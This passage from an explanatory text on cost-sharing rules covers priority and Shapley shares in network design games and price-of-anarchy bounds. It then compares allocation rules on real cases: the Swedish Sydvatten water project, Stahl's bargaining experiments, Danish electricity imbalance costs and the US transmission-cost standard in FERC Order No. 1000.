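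For other one-way networks without loops, the division relies on the threat of charging users more than a link costs. A user alone on a link pays twice its cost. If a link is not on the best route for its number of users, each of them except the highest-ranked pays twice its full cost. On the best route, the highest-ranked user pays almost nothing and the others split the cost. That tiny charge falls as the others' charges rise, so the highest-ranked user and the others always disagree about which of two routes is better, and users can't settle on separate routes. The only equilibrium puts everyone on the best route. With two or more users, the threats then never take effect and the price of anarchy is barely above 1. But a lone user still pays double, so the overall guarantee is only about 2.

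Knowing the network helps much less if users start from different places. Suppose 100 users each have a private link costing 1 dollar and can also reach a shared link costing 10, and all the links are one-way. The charge for a private link can't depend on who uses the other links, so it is the same whether or not the other users are present. If the rule charges at most 10 dollars for each private link, all 100 users can stay on their private links, because anyone who moved alone would pay at least 10. They then pay at least 100 dollars in total for connections that could have cost 10. If the rule charges more than 10 for somebody's private link, that person pays at least 10 for a 1-dollar connection when nobody else is present. In both cases, users pay at least ten times the lowest possible cost. In general, with k users, the ratio is at least √k, and it is at least k if the rule may not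 overcharge.

Two-way links make a better guarantee possible, but knowing the network does not generally bring the ratio below the order of log k. Christodoulou and Sgouritsa (2015), in *Designing Networks with Good Equilibria under Uncertainty*, found an exception for *outerplanar* networks, which can be drawn without crossings and with every junction on the outer edge. For these, a well-chosen priority order keeps the ratio below a constant. A constant bound is also possible on any two-way network if users' locations are random and the designer knows the probabilities.

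### Using a forecast

Gkatzelis, Kollias and colleagues study cost sharing when the designer has only a forecast, which may be wrong. In their first case, the designer has an estimate of the number of users, who all make the same trip through a series-parallel network. The cost of a link may rise with use in any way.

Enforcing the best plan for the forecast number of users is risky because the forecast may be wrong. Suppose one link costs 1 dollar for up to 99 users but 1,000 dollars for 100, and a second link costs 50 dollars for any number. For 100 users, the best plan puts everyone on the second link, and a rule could enforce this with large fines for using the first. But if only 99 people came, together they would have to pay 50 dollars or a fine, when the first link would have cost them 1 dollar.

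Gkatzelis, Kollias and colleagues therefore use a plan that adds users one at a time and never moves anyone already placed. Its budget doubles at each step, and it makes room for as many users as the current budget could serve. The budgets so far total less than twice the latest one, and the best plan costs at least half the latest one, since the previous budget was too small. So the plan costs less than four times the minimum, however many users there are. The designer runs it for the forecast number of users, notes how many it puts on each link and fines any users beyond that number.

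If the forecast is off by δ users and k actually come, the price of anarchy, counting fines, is at most

the smaller of 4(δ + 1) and 4k.

With a forecast of 100, the limit is 4 if 100 people come, 8 if 101 come and 44 if 110 come. The same percentage error matters more on large networks. If the forecast is 10,000 and 1% more people come, the limit is 404. Still, the best guarantee that Gkatzelis, Kollias and colleagues knew of without a forecast grows in proportion to k, and no such guarantee can grow more slowly than √k.

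Their second case is a two-way network with a common source and links of fixed cost, where the designer has a forecast of users' locations. The rule ranks the forecast locations using the cheapest tree that connects them, gives other places a rank based on the forecast locations near them, and charges each link to its highest-ranked user. If the forecast is right, the price of anarchy is at most 4. If the number of users is right but they appear a total distance D from where the designer expected them, the limit is

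4 + 6D / (lowest cost),

and it never exceeds the order of log k. If the cheapest network costs 1,000 dollars and the errors in location add up to 50, the limit rises only from 4 to 4.3. When the number of users may be wrong too, the limit also includes the logarithm of the number of people and forecast locations left without a match. Errors therefore do much less harm here than in the first case, partly because the rule needs no fines.

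### When extra users make a link more expensive

On a congested link, each extra user adds more to the total cost than the one before. Suppose a link costs q² when q users are on it, and a second link costs 2.10 for one user. If two users share the first link's cost equally, each pays 2 and neither wants to move, although separating would lower the total from 4 to 3.10. If each instead pays the cost it adds, in order of rank, user 1 pays 1 and user 2 pays 3, so user 2 moves to the second link.

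Christodoulou and colleagues prove that paying in order of rank always leads to the lowest total cost on series-parallel networks with rising marginal costs, provided everyone makes the same trip. The rule needs no information about the rest of the network. But on other one-way networks without loops, no rule that covers the cost exactly has a price of anarchy below the order of k. Rules that overcharge can't always keep the price of anarchy below 1.18 either, and Christodoulou and colleagues leave open whether they can keep it below any constant.

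Philipp von Falkenhausen and Tobias Harks allowed any cost functions and compared three classes of rules, mainly for users who each choose one of several parallel links. *Basic* rules must cover the cost and guarantee an equilibrium. Under *separable* rules, the shares on a link must also depend only on who uses it, but the designer can tailor them to the particular set of links. Under *uniform* rules, the shares must stay the same whatever other links exist. With the best basic and separable rules, the price of stability is on the order of log k and the price of anarchy is on the order of k.

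Under uniform rules, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. *Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (2014) reports that three users of different sizes and three parallel links are enough to make it arbitrarily large. The paper adds that two users are enough on a more complicated network, even if marginal costs never fall and depend only on the number of users. A useful guarantee for uniform rules therefore has to assume something about how steeply costs can rise.

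### Shapley shares for users of different sizes

When users differ in size, proportional shares may leave a network without an equilibrium. Kollias and Roughgarden solve this in *Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games* by charging each user its Shapley share of a link's cost.

Suppose a link's cost is the cube of its total traffic, and two users with traffic of 1 and 2 share the link, so the cost is 27. Proportional shares would be 9 and 18. Under the Shapley value, each user pays the average of what it adds to the cost when it comes first and when it comes second. The small user adds 1 if it comes first and 27 − 8 = 19 if it comes second, so it pays 10, and the large user pays 17.

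This small change restores the potential function and guarantees an equilibrium. The payments on joining add up to 18 in either order (1 + 17 or 8 + 10), whereas under proportional shares they would add up to 19 in one order and 17 in the other.

For links with a fixed cost, where the ordinary Shapley value ignores size, Kollias and Roughgarden use the weighted version that draws the last place in the queue first. Small users are more likely to get the later places, where they pay nothing. On a 30-dollar link, users of sizes 1, 2 and 1 pay 7, 16 and 7 dollars, compared with 7.50, 15 and 7.50 under proportional sharing.

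The price of stability is then of order log k if users' sizes differ by at most a fixed factor, and at most of order √k if the sizes are 1, 2, 3, ..., k. It can approach k when sizes are very spread out. Under proportional sharing, even when an equilibrium exists, it can be as large as the total size of all users, with sizes scaled so that the smallest is 1.

On congested links, by contrast, the Shapley value has the worse guarantee. The table gives the price of anarchy when the cost per unit of traffic can rise as fast as the stated power of total traffic.

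| Highest power | Proportional shares, if an equilibrium exists | Shapley shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Second | 9.91 | 12.63 |
| Third | 47.8 | 101.6 |
| Fourth | 277 | 1,118 |

The two rules are identical when the cost per unit rises linearly, which is why proportional sharing always has an equilibrium in that case. In other cases, the rule that guarantees an equilibrium has a weaker limit on waste, and the difference grows quickly.

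### The best rule that guarantees an equilibrium

Gkatzelis, Kollias and Roughgarden prove in *Optimal Cost-Sharing in General Resource Selection Games* that, when marginal costs rise, the Shapley value has the lowest price of anarchy of any rule that covers the cost exactly, guarantees an equilibrium and bases a link's charges only on its own users.

If a link's total cost grows at most with the square of its traffic, the Shapley value's price of anarchy is 2.62. The Shapley value can also be weighted, with each user's weight set to some power of its size. Any such version other than the Shapley value itself has a price of anarchy of at least 4, and always putting the smallest users first gives 5.83.

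This applies to the worst network, and another rule can do better on a particular one. In one of their examples, users of sizes 1 and 2 choose between a link costing the square of its traffic and a link costing 3 per unit. Under the Shapley value, both can stay on the first link, paying 3 and 6, because they would pay the same on the second. If the smaller user has priority, it pays 1 on the first link, and the larger user would pay 8 there. The larger user therefore moves to the second link and pays 6, so the total cost falls from 9 to 7.

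In another example, the smaller user chooses between links b and c, and the larger user chooses between links a and b. Link a costs the square of its traffic, and the other two cost half as much for the same traffic. Under the Shapley value, the smaller user takes c and the larger takes b, for a total of 2.50. If the smaller user has priority instead, it can stay on b, because it pays 0.50 there whether or not the larger user joins. The larger user would pay 4 on either of its links, so it may stay on a, which brings the total to 4.50.

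This does not conflict with the perfect score of priority rules on series-parallel networks, because those results assume everyone makes the same trip. Gkatzelis, Kollias and Roughgarden leave open which rule is best in general when all users have the same choices.

They also report the effect of dropping one of the three requirements. If an equilibrium in definite routes need not exist, proportional sharing is essentially optimal when link costs are polynomials, and its limit on waste also applies to equilibria in which users choose routes at random. A network operator who doesn't mind traffic shifting from day to day may therefore prefer proportional shares. If the designer may overcharge, the obvious rule of charging each user everything it adds to the cost has a worse price of anarchy than any weighted Shapley value.

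### Why a guaranteed equilibrium requires a queue

The proof that the Shapley value is optimal relies on a theorem by Ragavendran Gopalakrishnan, Jason Marden and Adam Wierman. They showed that if a rule uses only information about each link's own users and guarantees an equilibrium on every network, it must be a *generalized weighted Shapley value*. This family includes rules that put users in ranked groups and use weights to draw a random order within each group. A single group with equal weights gives the Shapley value, and a separate group for each user gives a strict priority order.

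To see what can go wrong outside the family, suppose a rule ranks three users in a circle. A pays when it shares a link with B, B pays when it shares with C, and C pays when it shares with A. Each pair has a link that costs 1 dollar, and each user needs one of its two links. To reach the link that the other user would pay for if they shared it, a user also needs a private link that costs 10 cents.

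If A is on the link it can share with B, B joins it and pays only 10 cents. C can't share that link, so it takes the one it can share with A and pays 1 dollar. A then moves there and pays 10 cents. That leaves B alone, paying 1.10, so B moves to the link it can share with C and pays 1 dollar. C follows B, which leaves A alone. A then returns to its original link, B follows, and the cycle starts again. No choice of links is an equilibrium, because B wants to share with A, A with C, and C with B.

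The theorem also allows rules that collect more or less than the real cost, but they must still divide what they collect according to a weighted Shapley value. The theorem doesn't cover the resource-aware rules above, which a designer can tailor to a particular network.

### A better worst equilibrium can mean a worse best one

Priority removed the bad equilibrium on the two parallel links, but also the good one when three users had private links. Vinod Ramaswamy, Dario Paccagnan and Jason Marden found that such a trade-off can be unavoidable. They studied covering problems, in which each participant chooses what to cover, such as a place for a sensor to watch, and covering the same thing twice adds no value. The rule decides how much credit participants get when they cover the same thing.

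Suppose sensor 1 can watch X or Y, each worth 1, and sensor 2 can watch X or a place worth nothing. If each sensor earns only the value it adds, sensor 1 can stay on X while sensor 2 watches the worthless place, because sensor 2 would earn nothing by joining sensor 1. They then cover a value of 1 out of a possible 2. If two sensors on the same place instead get 42% of its value each, sensor 2 joins sensor 1 on X, and sensor 1 then moves to Y, which brings the value covered to 2.

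But the second rule can also ruin a good outcome. Suppose both sensors can watch either place, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.40. The best plan is to watch one each, for a total of 1.40. This plan is an equilibrium when sensors get credit only for what they add. Under the 42% rule, the sensor on Y gains by moving to X, where it gets 0.42, so the only equilibrium has both sensors watching X.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden worked out exactly how much a designer must weaken the guarantee for the best equilibrium to improve the guarantee for the worst. If the best plan is always an equilibrium, the worst equilibrium may achieve only half of the possible value. A designer can raise the guarantee for the worst equilibrium to 63%, but the best equilibrium may then achieve no more than 63%. They also showed that a rule can improve on this trade-off if it can use one more fact about the whole system,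 which is how the worst-performing participant is doing.

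## What people and institutions choose when they divide costs

The municipalities of Skåne, in southern Sweden, divided the cost of a joint water project by population, a rule that none of the theorems supports. Theorems can show which properties a rule has, but we have to look at people's choices to learn which rules they accept.

### Eighteen municipalities in Sweden

In the 1940s, some of the municipalities began to worry that their local water sources would run short. Several of them formed the Sydvatten Company, which in the late 1960s began planning an 80-kilometre tunnel from Lake Bolmen, outside the region. By about 1980, according to Young and colleagues, the project's cost had risen sharply, demand was growing more slowly than expected and local sources looked more plentiful. These changes raised doubts about the population formula.

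The tunnel would not affect the water supply until the late 1980s, so Young and colleagues estimated the cost of a smaller project. It would use two lakes and local groundwater to meet the demand that planners in 1970 had forecast for 1980. We therefore can't use their figures to determine who overpaid for the tunnel. Costs are in millions of Swedish crowns.

| Group | Municipalities | Population (thousands) | Cost alone | Cost added by joining last |
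| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ängelholm | 5 | 85.0 | 21.95 | 17.36 |
| Helsingborg | 4 | 176.3 | 17.08 | 9.85 |
| Kävlinge | 2 | 26.8 | 10.91 | 0.82 |
| Lund | 1 | 69.0 | 15.88 | 6.40 |
| Malmö | 3 | 287.3 | 20.81 | 12.89 |
| Trelleborg | 3 | 59.5 | 21.98 | 14.06 |

Separate systems would cost 108.61 million and a joint one 83.82 million, a saving of 24.79 million. Three groups, Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund, could achieve two-thirds of that saving on their own, because a joint system for them would cost 27.26 million instead of 43.87 million for separate ones. Helsingborg and Malmö each own one of the lakes and would save nothing by sharing a system with each other.

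Costs aren't submodular here. Malmö adds 15.22 million to the cost of serving Lund alone, but 20.81 million to the cost of serving Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund, presumably because Lund can then use Helsingborg's lake. The Shapley value is therefore not guaranteed to be in the core, and in this case it is outside the core.

| Rule | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg | In the core? |
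| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 | No |
| Water demand | 13.07 | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 | No |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 19.54 | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 | No |
| Shapley value | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 | No |
| Nucleolus | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 | Yes |
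| Nucleolus per member | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 | Yes |
| Proportional nucleolus | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 | Yes |

Population shares overcharge Malmö, and they also overcharge Helsingborg by 3.92 million. The Shapley value overcharges Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund as a group by only 0.43 million, which is probably less than the error in the cost estimates.

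Young and colleagues then tested cost monotonicity by adding a 4 million overrun to the joint project and keeping all other costs the same. The charges change as follows.

| Rule | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | +1.88 | +0.91 | −0.16 | +0.07 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Nucleolus | +0.41 | +1.19 | −0.49 | +1.19 | +0.84 | +0.84 |
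| Shapley value | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Nucleolus per member | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Proportional nucleolus | +0.25 | +0.74 | +1.20 | +1.17 | +0.32 | +0.32 |

The engineers' method and the ordinary nucleolus both cut Kävlinge's bill because the project became more expensive. The proportional nucleolus divides the extra cost in proportion to what each group saves by taking part, so Kävlinge and Lund, which save the most, pay most of the overrun.

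This is a harsh test for core rules, because an overrun of 4 million empties the core. Including Helsingborg would then add 13.85 million to the cost of serving everyone else, Kävlinge 4.82 million and Lund 10.40 million. A core division would have to charge the three at least those amounts, 29.07 million in total, but together they could supply themselves for 27.26 million. Any rule would therefore charge some group more than it would pay to supply itself.

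Young and colleagues favoured one core rule, the per-member rule, in their 1979 working paper but switched to another, the proportional nucleolus, in their published report, according to Stahl (1981) in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources*. Reinhard Selten had pointed out that the per-member rule can charge a participant who adds nothing to the cost of any coalition. The rule would also make tiny participants pay as much of a cost overrun as very large ones, which Young and colleagues called unacceptable.

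Their 1982 paper is more cautious than the report, concluding that no method is best everywhere, although the engineers' method may be one of the worst. Dividing costs by a single criterion such as population may be better than that method if everyone thinks the criterion fair and nobody disputes the figures. The proportional nucleolus passed every test except simplicity, but it would have been hard to persuade people to accept it. It gives Kävlinge a discount of 68% on its stand-alone cost and Ängelholm a discount of 7%.

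### Planners at the bargaining table

In November 1979, six Swedish planners, most of them working on water supply, bargained over the same costs in an experiment described in *A Gaming Experiment on Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Stahl, 1980). Each planner was assigned at random to represent one of the six groups, received its stand-alone cost in cash, at one crown per million, and could keep whatever they saved. They had a table of every coalition's cost, but no information about population, demand or any of the rules above. A coalition took effect if it lasted ten minutes.

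Malmö and Trelleborg joined together after three minutes and split their saving equally. Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund took eight minutes to agree. Helsingborg proposed equal charges, but Kävlinge resisted, and they couldn't agree on equal savings either. They settled on charges roughly proportional to their stand-alone costs, at 10.53, 6.82 and 9.91 million respectively.

That left Ängelholm alone. Adding it to the group of three would have saved only 0.26 million, and one player said that in reality they would never enlarge a group for so little. The game ended there, with a total cost of 88.62 million. The planners had achieved about four-fifths of the possible saving and missed the remaining 4.80 million, although a division that benefited all six was available.

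Stahl discussed with the players what a full agreement would have looked like and estimated charges, in millions, of 21.15 for Ängelholm, 9.70 for Helsingborg, 6.00 for Kävlinge, 9.10 for Lund, 18.37 for Malmö and 19.50 for Trelleborg. Most players seemed to favour this reconstruction, but they did not sign it.

Six more games followed. Regional planners in Tuscany played one, twelve doctoral students from Lund played two (Stahl 1980, *Cost Allocation in Water Resources*), and eighteen scientists at IIASA played three. The scientists first heard an hour's lecture on the rules. In two of their games, each player also received a "consultant's report" in favor of a rule that suited that player's group.

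One way to compare an agreement with a rule is to add up the absolute differences between their two sets of charges. The table gives these totals, in millions of crowns, for the planners' reconstructed division and four of the signed agreements.

| Rule | Swedish planners | Students, game 1 | Students, game 2 | Scientists, game 2 | Scientists, game 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nucleolus | 4.7 | 16.9 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
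| Shapley value | 5.8 | 12.9 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 7.4 | 18.9 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 10.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Equal shares | 34.2 | 17.7 | 26.7 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| Water demand | 35.5 | 37.7 | 27.2 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Population | 54.3 | 59.1 | 48.0 | 55.1 | 51.9 |

The Shapley value and the nucleolus come closest overall, though no player seems to have calculated either during the bargaining. Stahl attributes the Shapley value's close fit to players building coalitions step by step, much as players join one at a time in the queue used to calculate it. The proportional nucleolus, which Young and colleagues preferred, did worse than the ordinary nucleolus in all five columns.

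Population shares, the rule that the real municipalities used, are the furthest from every agreement in the games. This may be because the games supplied a table of coalition costs that nobody could dispute, while the real municipalities had no such table and could count population easily. A lack of population figures is a less likely explanation. The first group of planners had none, so they couldn't have used population shares, but the Italian planners had figures for both population and demand and discussed them at length, and Stahl found no effect on the outcome.

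The lecture may explain why all three of the scientists' games ended in the core, when none of the first four did. In the planners' reconstructed division, Helsingborg pays 9.70 million although it adds 9.85 million to the cost. This violation of the core is easy to spot once someone has explained the idea. Stahl therefore suggests giving each party just two numbers, its stand-alone cost and the cost it adds by joining last, as the upper and lower limits on its bill. The consultants' reports seemed to have no influence. Players read them at the start and, as far as Stahl could see, never referred to them again.

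Seven games are too few to rank the rules, as Stahl says repeatedly, and the stakes were small. Even more games wouldn't show what people consider fair, because a bargained agreement shows what they will settle for when each argues for their own side. Kävlinge did well because it had good alternatives, and would have done so whether or not any of the players thought the result was fair.

### People with nothing to gain

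In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen (2022) studied what people consider fair by asking participants with no stake in the outcome to divide a reward among three others. Participants first saw what each subset of the three could earn together. Their recommendations were noisy, but on the whole they fell between equal division and the Shapley value. Participants differed in how far they moved from equal division towards the Shapley value.

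A fixed mixture of these two rules satisfies budget balance, symmetry and additivity. It violates the null player axiom, because someone who contributes nothing still gets part of the equal share. Theorists have objected mostly to additivity, but many people apparently think that belonging to the group entitles someone to a share.

For the three-town waterworks, a rule halfway between the two would charge A 4.42, B 5.17 and C 6.42 million dollars. But people may feel differently about sharing a bill than about sharing a reward. Someone who pays for a facility they don't use has a reason to complain, unlike someone lucky enough to get part of a prize without contributing.

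Impartial judgments avoid the influence of bargaining power, but they are only evidence of what people think is fair. If most people favour a compromise, they will probably accept it, but their support is weaker evidence that it is right.

### Electricity bills in Denmark

Companies that buy electricity in advance pay when their forecasts are wrong. If several companies pool their errors, one company's surplus can offset another's shortage. In *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, Eriksen and Kazempour (2026) use hourly data for 2024 to study how to divide the remaining cost among 19 Danish consumers who share a solar plant. Pooling lowered the cost by 10%, to €179,981.

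Under the assumed pricing system, a group pays a penalty only when its error makes the whole power system's imbalance worse. Costs therefore aren't submodular, and the Shapley value need not be in the core. Suppose the system is short of power and each missing megawatt costs €10. A consumer who is short by 2 megawatts pays €20, and a newcomer with 1 megawatt to spare cuts that to €10. But if the first consumer has already joined another with 3 megawatts to spare, the pair has a surplus and pays nothing, so the same newcomer saves it nothing. The newcomer adds more to the larger group's cost (€0) than to the smaller group's (−€10), which submodularity rules out.

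Eriksen and Kazempour compare six rules against a flat rate per unit of electricity. *Marginal pricing* charges each consumer for its error at the price the whole portfolio faces in that hour, and pays consumers whose errors offset the portfolio's. The *Gately point* sets charges so that, if any one consumer left, the ratio of the others' loss to that consumer's own loss would be the same whichever consumer it was.

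| Rule | Coalition costs needed | Smallest saving of any coalition (€) | Total collected (€) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat rate | 1 | −32,486 | 179,981 |
| Marginal pricing | 1 | 0 | 179,981 |
| Shapley value | 524,288 | 3.20 | 179,981 |
| Gately point | 39 | 10.20 | 179,981 |
| Nucleolus | 524,288 | 14.60 | 179,981 |
| Cost added by joining last | 20 | 29.20 | 168,986 |
| VCG | 20 | 84.60 | −10,995 |

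On these data, the Shapley value is just inside the core, while the flat rate is far outside it. The flat rate charges some consumers more than twice what they would pay alone, and it mainly benefits the largest consumer, which uses more electricity than the other 18 combined. Eriksen and Kazempour conclude that replacing the flat rate matters much more than choosing among the rules that cover the cost exactly. The pattern is the same in the Swedish figures, where dividing costs by population gives results far from those of every other method.

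When the service is worth at least its stand-alone cost to everyone, the Gately point has the same formula as the engineers' separable costs–remaining benefits method. Both start from the cost each participant adds by joining last and move every charge the same fraction of the way towards the stand-alone cost. The engineers' method therefore also gives charges in the core here, with a larger margin than the Shapley value, and needs only 39 cost calculations. Young and colleagues considered it one of the worst methods on the basis of one case study, which is evidently too little evidence to dismiss a rule.

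VCG leaves a deficit of €190,976, more than the entire cost, because the company that manages the portfolio collects nothing and pays consumers €10,995. The deficit is this large because Eriksen and Kazempour's version of VCG charges each consumer only for its effect on the others and leaves out the cost of its own error. The version used for the waterworks would charge each consumer the cost it adds by joining last, which would leave a deficit of €10,995, or 6% of the cost. VCG's truthfulness has no value here, because the company makes all the forecasts and consumers have nothing to misreport.

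### Who pays for American power lines

Regulators rarely prescribe any of these formulas. In Order No. 1000, issued in 2011, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission required that each party's share of the cost of new regional transmission lines be at least roughly commensurate with the benefits it receives. Each region chooses how to measure benefits, but may not charge parties that receive none unless they agree to pay.

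This standard is closest to the view that shares should be proportional to something measurable. If a line costs $100 million and is worth $150 million to one region and $50 million to another, they should pay about $75 million and $25 million. The ban on charging those who don't benefit prevents the worst kind of overpayment, but the standard doesn't account for what each region could have built without the other. If the first region could have met its own needs for $60 million, a charge of $75 million would meet the standard but fall outside the core, because the region would pay more than it would have alone.
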